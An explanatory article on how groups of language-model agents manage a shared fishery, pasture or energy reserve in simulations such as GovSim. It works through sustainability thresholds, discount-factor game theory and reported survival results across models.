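# Cooperation and exploitation among language-model agents that share a common resource

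## The shared-resource game and its language-model players

A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, grazing land or groundwater, is shared by many users, and what one takes is no longer available to the others. Since 2024, researchers have used simulations of such resources to study groups of language-model agents. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue any text it is given. It becomes an agent when other software sends it a description of a situation and carries out the action stated in its reply. In these studies, a handful of agents repeatedly harvest from a shared lake or pasture, and the researchers record how long the resource lasts.

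The dilemma comes from economics and ecology. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. The owner of an extra animal gets its whole value, while everyone who uses the land shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and one more animal brings its owner 100 but does 300 of damage. The owner's share of that damage is 30, so he gains 70 by adding the animal. The other nine have the same incentive, and once all ten have added an animal, each has gained 100 and lost 300. This can happen even if no herdsman is malicious or miscalculates. According to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, the Oxford political economist William Forster Lloyd used the same reasoning in 1832 to explain why cattle on English commons were so stunted.

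Real communities often avoid this outcome. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of villagers, fishers and irrigators who had kept shared resources going under rules they made themselves. This work, which also produced design principles for such rules, won her the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics. Her cases differ from Hardin's partly because his pasture is open to anyone, whereas the members of her communities knew one another and could talk. In the simulations below, which fall between these two settings, membership is closed and the agents can talk, but in the basic version no rule binds them and they face no penalty for breaking a promise.

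The same literature also covers two related games. In a public goods game, players choose how much of their own money to pay into a pot, which grows by some factor and is then split equally among them, so each player is tempted to contribute too little. In a collective-risk game, players pay towards a common target over several rounds, and if the group misses it, everyone may lose whatever they kept. In the common-pool game, players instead take from a shared resource, and each unit taken leaves less for the others.

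### The Governance of the Commons Simulation

Most later studies adapt the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke fish in a lake that starts at its capacity of 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double at the end of each month, up to that capacity. If the stock (the amount present at the start of a month) falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

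One month goes as follows.

1. Each agent looks back over its record of earlier months and plans.
2. Each agent privately states a catch between 0 and 100 tons. All five commit before any of them learns what the others chose.
3. The software removes the fish. If the five requests add up to more than the lake holds, it hands out the stock one unit at a time to agents picked at random, until the fish run out.
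4. The agents meet in a group chat, where a "mayor" announces what each of them caught. They can then discuss whatever they like: propose a quota, complain about a large catch, make promises.
5. The remaining fish reproduce, and the next month begins.

The agents harvest before they talk, so in the first month a group whose members all take large catches can empty the lake before anyone has had a chance to suggest a limit. Researchers can switch off the mayor's report, which would let an agent lie about its catch.

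GovSim has two other versions of the same game. In the pasture version, the agents are shepherds who decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of grass. Each flock eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution version, the agents own factories on a river. Each pallet of widgets they produce pollutes one percent of the water, and the unpolluted water doubles. All three versions use the same mathematics and differ only in their wording and in how many quantities an agent has to track: fish alone in the lake, sheep and grass on the pasture, and widgets and water on the river. Because the incentives are the same, any difference in behaviour between versions must come from how a model reads the description.

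### How much the group can take

The central quantity is the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that leaves the stock no smaller in the next round. Piatti and colleagues write it as

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, x is a possible total harvest and g is the growth multiplier. After a harvest of x, the lake holds h(t) − x, which grows to g times that amount. The condition requires the result to be at least as large as the stock the month began with. Solving for x gives x ≤ h(t)(g − 1)/g. With doubling, g = 2 and the threshold is half the stock. A full lake can therefore give up 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons to each of five agents. Slower growth would make the game much harsher: with g = 1.25 the group could take only a fifth of the stock.

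The threshold falls as the stock shrinks, so even small excesses are dangerous. Suppose four agents each take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 15. The group then catches 55 tons, only five more than a full lake can sustain.

| Month | Stock | Threshold | Equal share | Total catch | Left in lake | Next stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 9 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
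| 3 | 70 | 35 | 7 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The shortfall from a full lake grows from 10 tons to 30 to 70, because each month doubles the previous shortfall and adds another 10 tons. In the fourth month the agents ask for 55 tons again, but only 30 remain. The lake can recover just as fast if the group reacts. If it has dropped to 60 tons and the five agents take 10 tons between them, the remaining 50 double to 100 and the lake is full again after one month. Taking less than 50 tons from a full lake gives up some of that month's catch without increasing later ones, because the lake cannot hold more than 100 tons.

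Later studies keep this structure but alter the numbers, sometimes in ways that change the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses four agents and a pool of 120 that also doubles, but each round it gives every player an equal share of whatever remains in the pool. Taking three units earns a player 1 and lowers everyone's share by 0.75, so the taker gains 0.25 while the group loses 2. This matches Hardin's arithmetic, but the immediate reward for leaving units in the pool, which GovSim lacks, weakens the incentive to take. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) requires each of five agents to have 7 units a round to stay in the game, and in its harshest version the lake's capacity shrinks to 56. The sustainable harvest is then 28 and the agents need 35, so restraint alone cannot save everyone.

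Other adaptations change the scale or the definition of failure. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has between 4 and 20 agents, a stock of 3,000 and 15 rounds. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), a run also counts as collapsed once the first agent starves, even if plenty of the resource is left. Surviving eight rounds can therefore mean different things in two papers that both cite GovSim.

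### Scoring a run

Piatti and colleagues use six measures because, they argue, no single number can describe the outcome of a game in which players' interests partly conflict. The table shows five of them for the run above, assuming that the random allocation in month 4 gives each agent 6 tons.

| Measure | Definition | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | The last month that begins with more than 5 tons in the lake | 4 of 12 |
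| Survival rate | The share of runs that reach month 12 | This run counts as a failure |
| Total gain | The sum of one agent's catches | 36 tons for four agents, 51 for the fifth; average 39 |
| Efficiency | The group's whole catch as a share of 12 × 50 = 600 tons, with a maximum of 100% | 195 / 600 = 32.5% |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total gains | 93.8% |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same. Here it is the sum of the absolute differences in total gain over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by twice the number of agents times the group's total. The fifth agent differs from each of the other four by 15 tons, so the differences sum to 120 and the coefficient is 120 / (2 × 5 × 195), or about 0.062. Equality is one minus the coefficient, so the run scores nearly 94% even though one agent took over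 40% more than any of the others.

Survival time also fails to register overfishing in the final month. A group that catches 50 tons a month for eleven months and then empties the lake in the twelfth still has a survival time of 12 under the printed definition, because that month began with a full lake. The group has caught 650 tons, but efficiency is capped and doesn't count the extra 50. GovSim ran each model five times per scenario, so a single run changes the survival rate for that scenario by 20 percentage points.

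Piatti and colleagues define the sixth measure, over-usage, as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainability threshold. Their printed formula compares a single agent's catch with f(t), which is the limit for the whole group. If the formula is taken literally, an agent over-uses a full 100-ton lake only by taking more than 50 tons alone, and the example run scores 0% even though it destroys the fishery.

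The code evidently measures over-usage against each agent's equal share of the threshold, not the threshold itself. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the experiments with an updated copy of the original code. In one set of runs, every agent caught exactly 20 tons in the first month, and the over-usage score was 100%. Twenty is far below the group's threshold of 50 but twice the equal share of 10, so the comparison must be with the equal share. An optional prompt line in the original paper also suggests this. It warns that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than f(t), which makes sense only if f(t) there means one agent's portion, and the pollution version of the line gives the figure as 10. The paper apparently uses f(t) for both the group's threshold and the equal share.

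In the example run, 16 of the 20 catches exceed the equal share, giving a score of 80%. Only the fifth agent exceeds it in month 1, but all five do from month 2 onwards, because 10 tons each is too much for a lake of 90 tons. Twelve of the 16 excessive catches belong to the other four agents, who never changed from the catch that was sustainable at the start. The score therefore reflects pressure on the lake reasonably well, but it poorly identifies who started the overfishing.

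Even this reading does not fully explain the original figures. Several one-month runs in Piatti and colleagues' tables have an over-usage of 35.71%, which is five in fourteen. Five agents make only five catches in a month, so the possible scores are multiples of 20%, and the denominator must have included something besides catches. Later papers treat the formula differently. Borah writes the equal share into it explicitly. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, repeat the printed version. Rehm applies that version literally, finds that it flags barely one percent of harvests at most, and replaces it with "overshoot", the share of rounds in which the group's total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity. The example run would score 75% on overshoot. The month in which the agents empty the lake does not count, because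 their catch of 30 tons is less than half the lake's capacity of 100. Over-usage figures are useful for comparing conditions within one study, but they may not measure the same thing across studies.

### How a language model plays

Each agent in GovSim is a separate instance of a language model, and in the basic experiments all five use the same model, which is called self-play. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to supply everything it needs as text. Piatti and colleagues adapted the generative agents design, originally meant to simulate the daily lives of characters in a small town, and kept only the few activities a fishery requires.

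A harvest request begins with the rules: the size of the lake, the doubling, the names of the other four agents, and an income of $1,000 per ton. The place and date follow, then a list of dated "key memories", such as how many fish the lake held and what the agent caught last time. The request ends by asking how many tons the agent will catch this month, with an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer after "Answer:". The software extracts the number and saves the reasoning for researchers to inspect.

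The chat works similarly. An agent receives the conversation so far, writes its next contribution, and says whether the conversation can end there or who should speak next. Afterwards it notes anything it should remember for planning. In a separate reflection step, the agent receives its recent memories and draws more general conclusions from them. In one sample memory from the paper, the community has agreed on a limit of 10 tons per person. A norm in GovSim is thus a sentence in each agent's notes, which the agent reads before its next harvest and may or may not act on.

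Piatti and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model picks its most probable continuation, though they acknowledge that some randomness remains in the hardware and in commercial services. They also wrote the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards either greed or cooperation. The prompt gives every agent the aim of earning as much as it can for itself "in the long run" and mentions that agents may use the chat to negotiate and persuade. It includes no instruction to care about the other agents or to disregard them. The researchers added a character with such instructions only for particular tests, such as one with a greedy newcomer.

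The GovSim prompt is neutral between greed and cooperation, but if it leans anywhere, it leans towards restraint. Each agent's goal is its own income over the long run, which gives it a selfish reason to preserve the fish stock. The rules also include a worked example in which five fishermen take 6 tons each from a lake of 90 tons, and the stock recovers to 100. Their total catch of 30 tons is well under the threshold of 45, so a model that copied the example would fish cautiously. Both details count against reading a collapse in GovSim as the result of selfish instructions.

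### Whether the agents know when the game ends

The simulation stops after 12 months, but the published prompts do not include this limit. They mention only "many months" in the fishery and the long term on the pasture. An agent that knew which month was the last could take whatever was left without reducing its future income, but with no stated end, it has to allow for the possibility of another month.

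The fishery example in *Theory of Scene* (2026), an adaptation of GovSim, keeps the same lake and doubling fish population but lists a horizon of 12 months and labels the first round "Month 1 of 12". If the agents see those labels, they know which round is the last, whereas GovSim's agents could reasonably expect the fishing to continue.

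## What restraint is worth to a self-interested agent

An egoistic agent aims only to maximize its own total reward. Whether it should still leave fish in the lake depends on how much it values later catches, and the five-agent fishery is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much it must value them for restraint to be worthwhile.

### When the fishing has no fixed end

Suppose the lake is full at 100 tons and four of the five agents take 10 tons each every month, whatever the fifth does. If the fifth also takes 10, the lake refills every month. If it instead takes the 60 tons the others leave, nobody catches anything again. Asking for more than 60 hardly helps, because the other four almost always get their 10 under the random rationing.

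To compare 60 tons now with 10 tons a month for ever, the agent needs a discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 saying how much a reward next month is worth compared with the same reward now. Ten tons next month are worth 10δ today, ten tons the month after are worth 10δ², and the whole stream adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, which means δ ≥ 5/6, or about 0.83.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the stream is worth 200 tons, and the agent does much better by showing restraint. At 0.75, the stream is worth only 40 tons, and the agent does better by emptying the lake.

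The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues for another month. If an agent values all months equally but thinks there is a one-in-six chance each month that the fishing stops, it makes the same calculation. It expects six months of fishing on average, and six catches of 10 equal one catch of 60.

If an agent takes one extra ton now, the lake holds two fewer tons next month. The other four agents keep taking 40 tons, so the agent has to cut its own next catch by two tons to refill the lake. It gains from the extra ton only if its discount factor δ is below 1/2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 therefore loses by overfishing slightly, even though it gains by taking everything.

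The larger the group, the more patient an agent must be for restraint to be worthwhile. With n agents, the sustainable share is 50/n tons each, while a defector can take 50 + 50/n. The discounted value of taking the sustainable share indefinitely, (50/n)/(1 − δ), is at least as large as the defector's catch when δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

| Agents | Sustainable share (tons) | Largest catch for one defector (tons) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
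|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| 50 | 1 | 51 | 50/51 ≈ 0.98 |

Slower regrowth further raises the threshold at which restraint benefits a self-interested agent. If the remaining stock multiplies by g instead of doubling, the same steps give a threshold of n/(n + g − 1), which is about 0.95 for five agents and g = 1.25.

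The economist Rögnvaldur Hannesson published a more general version of this bound in *Fishing as a Supergame* (1997). He considered countries that share a fish stock and respond to a defector by fishing the stock down until further fishing is unprofitable. As on Hardin's pasture, a country that overfishes keeps all of the gain but bears only part of the loss, so the temptation to defect grows with the number of countries. Putting the lake's figures into his formula gives n/(n + 1) again. In his own examples, which include the cost of fishing and much slower growth, cooperation is hard to sustain. With a maximum growth rate of 20% and low fishing costs, a discount factor of 0.90 supports cooperation between only two countries, 0.95 supports three, and 0.99 supports fifteen.

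All of this assumes that the agent can count on the others. Suppose it believes that the other four will keep to 10 tons for good with probability p, and that otherwise they will all try to empty the lake this month. In the bad case it gets about 20 tons by joining in and 10 by holding back. Restraint is then the better bet if

p × (10/(1 − δ) − 60) ≥ (1 − p) × 10.

The more patient a self-interested agent is, the less confident it needs to be that the others will hold back. At a discount factor of 0.95, restraint is worthwhile if there is at least a 7% chance that they will. The required chance rises to 20% at 0.90 and to 100% at exactly 5/6.

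### When the agents know the last month

Now suppose fishing stops after month 12 and the agent values all months equally. If the other four still take 10 tons every month, its best plan is to take 10 for eleven months and 60 in the last. That brings 170 tons, against 120 for taking 10 throughout. Each month the agent waits to take the 60 adds another 10 to its total. With discounting, the threshold is the same as before. Waiting one month replaces 60 now with 10 now and 60 next month, which is worthwhile if 10 + 60δ ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 5/6.

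This plan relies on the other four agents not anticipating the last month. Suppose instead that all five are self-interested and know the end date, that each knows this about the others, and that no promise is binding. In month 12 everyone asks for as much as possible, and the full lake yields about 20 tons each. An agent in month 11 that expects the others to take 10 tons again can either take 60 immediately or take 10 and then 20 in month 12, for a total of 30. Taking 60 is better, and the other four can reason the same way, so everyone asks for as much as possible in month 11 instead. An agent in month 10 then has the same choice between 60 and 30. This reasoning, called backward induction, repeats back to month 1, where each agent gets 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had.

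In month 11, an agent does better by taking a ton now than by leaving it, whatever the others do. A ton left in the lake becomes at most two tons, and the agent can expect a fifth of those, or 0.4 tons, in the coming scramble. A single owner would get back two tons for the one left behind, and two agents would get exactly one each, so the unravelling starts with groups of three or more.

People often don't behave this way. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note anecdotal and experimental evidence that people cooperate in long but finite games. One explanation they discuss is that players are unsure about each other. If an agent in month 11 of the fishery sees the others still taking 10, and thinks they are at least 75% likely to do so again in month 12, waiting is worth at least 60 tons and the unravelling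 stops there.

The value of restraint to a self-interested language-model agent therefore depends a lot on whether the prompt reveals the last month. The calculation without a fixed end applies to GovSim's agents. In the *Theory of Scene* version, an egoist that sees the month labels can rationally plan to grab the resource in the last month.

### Patience and selfishness

An agent may empty a lake because it is impatient or because it is selfish, and these are separate traits. Suppose an agent values each ton that another agent catches at w tons of its own, so that w = 0 describes an egoist and w = 1 an agent that cares about everyone equally. Conserving is then worth (10 + 40w)/(1 − δ) and emptying the lake is worth 60 + 40w, so conserving is at least as good if δ ≥ 50/(60 + 40w). This threshold falls from 5/6 for the egoist to 0.625 at w = 0.5 and 1/2 at w = 1.

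An egoist with a discount factor of 0.95 conserves the lake. A perfect altruist with a discount factor of 0.4 empties it, because it values the group's endless stream of 50 tons a month at 83 tons, less than the 100 available today. An egoist and an altruist with the same discount factor act differently only if that factor is between 1/2 and 5/6. Whether the lake survives is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of whether the agents care about others.

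In the fishery, enough patience makes restraint worthwhile because the alternative is total collapse. When overfishing is less destructive, patience alone may not be enough. The classic example is Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), which models two countries that share a fish stock. Each country takes account of the other's catch, but bases its decisions only on how many fish there are now, not on how the other has behaved.

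*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) restates the model with its full solution. If y is the stock left after fishing, the next stock is y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. An unfished stock settles at 1. Each country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, so a catch close to zero is extremely bad. When the countries act selfishly, each takes the fraction (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ) of the stock. Under a joint plan, the two together would take the fraction 1 − αδ.

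With α = 1/2 and δ very close to 1, the two countries together take half the stock each period under the joint plan, but a third each when they fish selfishly. The stock settles at about 1/2 under the joint plan and 1/3 under selfish fishing. Even though they are almost perfectly patient, the selfish countries overfish because each knows that the other will catch part of whatever it leaves behind. The stock survives because this growth rule lets a small stock recover quickly. In a variant where the remaining fish multiply by a constant, selfish fishing can drive the stock toward zero. With growth of 15% a period and a discount factor of 0.9, the stock grows by 3.5% a period under the joint plan and shrinks by about 6% under selfish fishing.

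The result changes if the two countries can remember past catches, as in Cave's (1987) *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*. They can then agree on a smaller catch and return to the selfish one for good if either country cheats. Amir and Nannerup take from Cave a condition for this threat to sustain the best joint plan. With a misprinted sign corrected and α = 1/2, the condition shows that the threat can work at discount factors of about 0.55 and above.

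The general form of this idea is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. In a game that the same players repeat without end, any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to can be an equilibrium, if the players are patient enough. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own behaviour alone. In the simplest proof, all players do their part until one deviates, and the rest then punish the deviator for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin showed when such threats are credible, meaning that the punishers would want to carry them out. In their construction, the punishment lasts a limited time, and any player who fails to punish becomes the next target.

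The basic theorem covers games that are the same in every round, but a lake's stock changes. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, a later paper on shared resources, credits the economist Prajit Dutta with extending the result in 1995 to games with a changing state, again for sufficiently patient players. In the fishery, part of the punishment comes from depletion itself, because a defector that empties the lake loses its own future catches, leaving none for the others to take away.

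The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict that cooperation will happen. In the fishery, everyone asking for the whole lake in month 1 is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, because holding back saves no fish if the other four take everything. Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, found infinitely many equilibria in a standard resource model, even among players who respond only to the current stock. In some, the stock stays near its efficient level for as long as one likes before overuse sets in. With enough players, using the resource as fast as possible is also an equilibrium. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, showed that selfish players who respond only to the current stock may even use a resource too little, though they always end up with less than they could have had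 together. What a group of selfish, patient agents will do therefore can't be predicted from theory alone.

### The energy-reserve experiment

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, compared the behaviour of language models with calculations of this type. In their setup, four "prosumers", households that both produce and consume power, share a reserve of electricity. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, which it can keep in its own battery or contribute in part to the reserve. At night each needs 10 kWh. It can switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand, then draws on its battery and may ask the reserve for the rest. It buys whatever it still lacks from the grid at high cost. If all four store their whole surplus and switch nothing off, each is 2.75 kWh short every night, and together they need 11 kWh from the reserve.

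The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. Each day it regrows by rS(1 − S/K), where S is the energy in it, K its capacity and r the regrowth rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and peaks when it is half full. Heavy use also wears down the capacity. The researchers varied only r, so that the group's demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth.

Each run used four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent was told to keep its own power supply going throughout the run. The agents could not communicate, see what the others did or look back at earlier rounds, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds. Besides the four main settings, the researchers tested a fast-regrowing reserve with higher demand, and the tightest main setting with more reasoning effort. They ran each model ten times in each of the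 six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

Each agent would have given up little by holding back. The group's demand was 11 kWh a night, 1.2 times peak regrowth. A half-full reserve regrows by 9.17 kWh a day, so the group could have kept it half full by using 1.83 kWh less each night. That is less than half a kWh per agent, and each could switch off 3 kWh. An empty reserve does not regrow, so once it runs out the group is short by the full 11 kWh every night.

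The main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half full, and 1 if it is always empty. The researchers also computed a "planner" benchmark, in which one decision-maker chooses a common policy for the benefit of all four agents, and an "open access" benchmark, in which each agent maximises its own discounted service, counting a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh switched off.

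| Reserve gap | Demand 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast regrowth | 1.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |
| Planner, δ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | – |
| Planner, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
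| Open access, δ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 | – |
| Open access, δ = 0.95 or 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. In the tightest main setting, agents with low reasoning effort drained the reserve to 0.5 kWh or less in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. Most of the cost came in the second half of the run, when the agents bought at least 93% of their grid electricity.

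The planner benchmark also sustains the reserve at a discount factor of 0.99 in the four main settings, so the groups could have avoided the depletion. Selfish agents in the open-access calculation sustain it too if their discount factor is about 0.94 or higher, so selfishness alone doesn't account for the result. The gaps in the main settings resemble those of selfish agents with discount factors of 0.90 to 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the groups as behaving "like impatient optimisers". They add that the comparison describes the path of the reserve and does not estimate any discount factor inside the models.

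The benchmarks are approximate. They allow only policies that use constant fractions, such as always requesting the same share of one's unmet need. The open-access search stops once no agent can find a change that improves its payoff by more than about 5%. The benchmarks also assume unlimited rounds, while the runs stopped after 24.

### Impatience or misjudgement

The results for at least one model, Grok, fit a simpler explanation better, which is that the agents do no optimising. Each agent would store its whole surplus, switch nothing off, and ask the reserve for everything it still lacks. Running the study's published equations with such agents gives reserve gaps close to Grok's: 0 at a demand of 1.0 (Grok's was 0.000), 0.356 at 1.1 (0.355), 0.582 at 1.2 (0.576), and about 0.72 with fast regrowth (0.717).

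The two scarcity figures, 0.356 and 0.582, also exactly match the open-access benchmark at 0.90. In these settings, a selfish optimiser with that discount factor apparently does best by showing no restraint. Grok's close match with the benchmark therefore can't show that it used a discount factor of 0.90 to weigh the future, since agents that never considered the future would have drained the reserve in the same way.

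The fast-regrowth condition distinguishes between the two explanations. Selfish optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 would produce a gap of only 0.193 in this condition, because restraint brings benefits sooner when the reserve recovers quickly. All three models produced gaps more than three times as large. If each model had a stable discount factor, the value that fits its results in the main settings should also fit its results here, but it doesn't. Extreme impatience would still fit Grok's results, since an agent that cares only about tonight also asks for everything it lacks. An agent that expects the other three to drain the reserve anyway might do the same.

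At demands of 0.8 and 1.0, the reserve stays at or above half full for all 24 rounds even when agents take all they need, so the models' good results there don't show that they were looking after it. In the main scarcity settings, GPT and Gemini had smaller gaps than the unrestrained agents. They did show some restraint there, but far too little to save the reserve.

The agents may also have misjudged the reserve because of how the prompt describes regrowth, as larger "when the reserve has room" and zero when it is full. This description is misleading when the reserve is less than half full, because regrowth then shrinks as the reserve empties. A patient agent that believed the description could conclude that drawing the reserve down makes it refill faster. The agents saw the expected inflow for the current round, but they had no record of earlier rounds and so could not notice it falling.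 The prompt included a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity, but that is a separate and much smaller effect.

The evidence from varying reasoning effort is mixed. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 with more reasoning, although its instructions and the value of later electricity stayed the same. That looks more like a better understanding of the problem than a change in patience. GPT and Grok did not improve. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could be chance, and Grok's barely changed. If they misunderstood the reserve, more reasoning did not correct it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, partial understanding of regrowth and failure to coordinate could all have produced the depletion, and that they could not distinguish these causes in their experiment.

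The older fishery results suggest more clearly that agents overfish because they misjudge the consequences, at least for the models of 2024. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 test problems in which it chose a harvest without a group discussion. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on these problems also kept the resource going for longer in the full game. The optional prompt line about everyone overfishing also helped the resource last longer, which is hard to explain if the agents already understood the consequences and didn't care about later months.

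## Why groups fail with no egoist among them

No agent in GovSim's basic self-play runs is told to be greedy, yet most groups tested in 2024 destroyed their resource. Piatti and colleagues tested sixteen models (they count fifteen, but their tables list sixteen), with five runs per model in each of the fishery, pasture and pollution versions. Eleven models did not reach month 12 in any of their 15 runs, and the other five reached it in some.

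| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

Groups that collapsed usually did so in the first month, before the agents had communicated. Agents running on Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B, Claude 3 Haiku and some other models used up the whole resource that early in every run.

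The results depended heavily on the wording of the scenario. Claude 3 Opus sustained the pasture in four runs out of five but ruined the river in the first month every time. GPT-4-turbo never lost the lake, but its pasture never lasted past the second month. Since the incentives are the same in all three versions, no fixed degree of patience or selfishness can explain these differences. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because an agent must track two quantities instead of one. That fits GPT-4-turbo's results, but Opus did better on the pasture than on the lake.

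A group that survived had not necessarily worked out the limit. GPT-4o's agents never let the lake's fish stock collapse, but each caught only 71 of the 120 tons available to it over the year. An agent that takes 6 tons every month ends up with 72, and the worked example in the prompt uses a catch of 6 tons, so GPT-4o may have copied that figure.

### Later models

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery in 2025 with three runs per model. Every model from the original study that they retested passed or failed as before, and GPT-4o's agents again averaged 71 tons. Of the four models they added, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per agent. With GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models, the fishery collapsed within about two months. Translating the prompts into Japanese made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11, and GPT-4o-mini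 still lasted one.

In the original results only large models succeeded, but this changed quickly. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could sustain the resource with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models with five times as many had failed in 2024. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, report that models trained to reason before they answer did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size.

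By 2026, some models routinely lasted 12 rounds. In Rehm's baseline for the first of several games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen 3.5 models did so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 10.4 rounds and Mistral Small 4 only 6.8. Mistral Large 3 averaged 11.2 rounds and almost never overfished, but on average fewer than two of its five agents survived. Rehm's agents need 7 units a round to survive, so the Mistral Large 3 groups may have failed by taking too little.

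GPT-5.4 Mini's groups shared their catch equally and reached exactly 70% efficiency in every run. Five agents would reach that efficiency if each took 7 units in every round, so this model too may have taken its catch size from a number in the rules. But groups of the same model drained the energy reserve in nearly every run of the tightest main setting.

A table that ranked all these models together would be misleading, because the studies changed the game as well as the players:

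- *Theory of Scene* removes the discussion, though its agents can still see what everyone harvested in earlier rounds. Its "total gain" adds up all the agents' harvests, so a perfect score in a five-agent group is about 600, where GovSim's is 120.
- Shen and colleagues run some groups with three agents, which makes the game easier. By the formula for the doubling lake, a selfish agent in a group of three needs a discount factor of only 0.75 to prefer restraint, against 0.83 in a group of five. They also combine the GovSim measures into a single weighted score.
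- Rehm's groups can lose members while the lake is still healthy, which cannot happen in GovSim.

The best evidence of progress therefore comes from the reproduction studies, which kept the original framework. Even in those studies, newer models may do better for a reason that has little to do with cooperation. Their training data may include the GovSim paper and its code, where the answer of 10 tons appears many times.

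### Misjudging the resource

Piatti and colleagues think most groups collapsed because the models could not foresee the effects of their catches, and Borah repeats this explanation. The main evidence comes from four tests of 150 problems each, which every model took outside the game. Piatti and colleagues then measured how closely the scores matched survival times using R², the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit accounts for.

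One test covered the basic rules and simple reasoning about them (R² = 0.69). Another was the solo harvest test described earlier (0.92). In the other two, the model had to work out the sustainable catch, first assuming that everyone harvests equally (0.76) and then predicting for itself what the others would do (0.82).

The test with the highest R² is the hardest to interpret, because choosing a harvest is nearly the same task as playing the game. A model that understood the lake perfectly but put immediate catch first would fail at both. The two threshold tests are better evidence of misjudgement, since their answers don't depend on the model's goals. But eleven of the sixteen models lasted less than two months on average, so the fit depends heavily on the other five. Those five were also among the most capable models of the time, and they may have had advantages other than a better understanding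 of regrowth.

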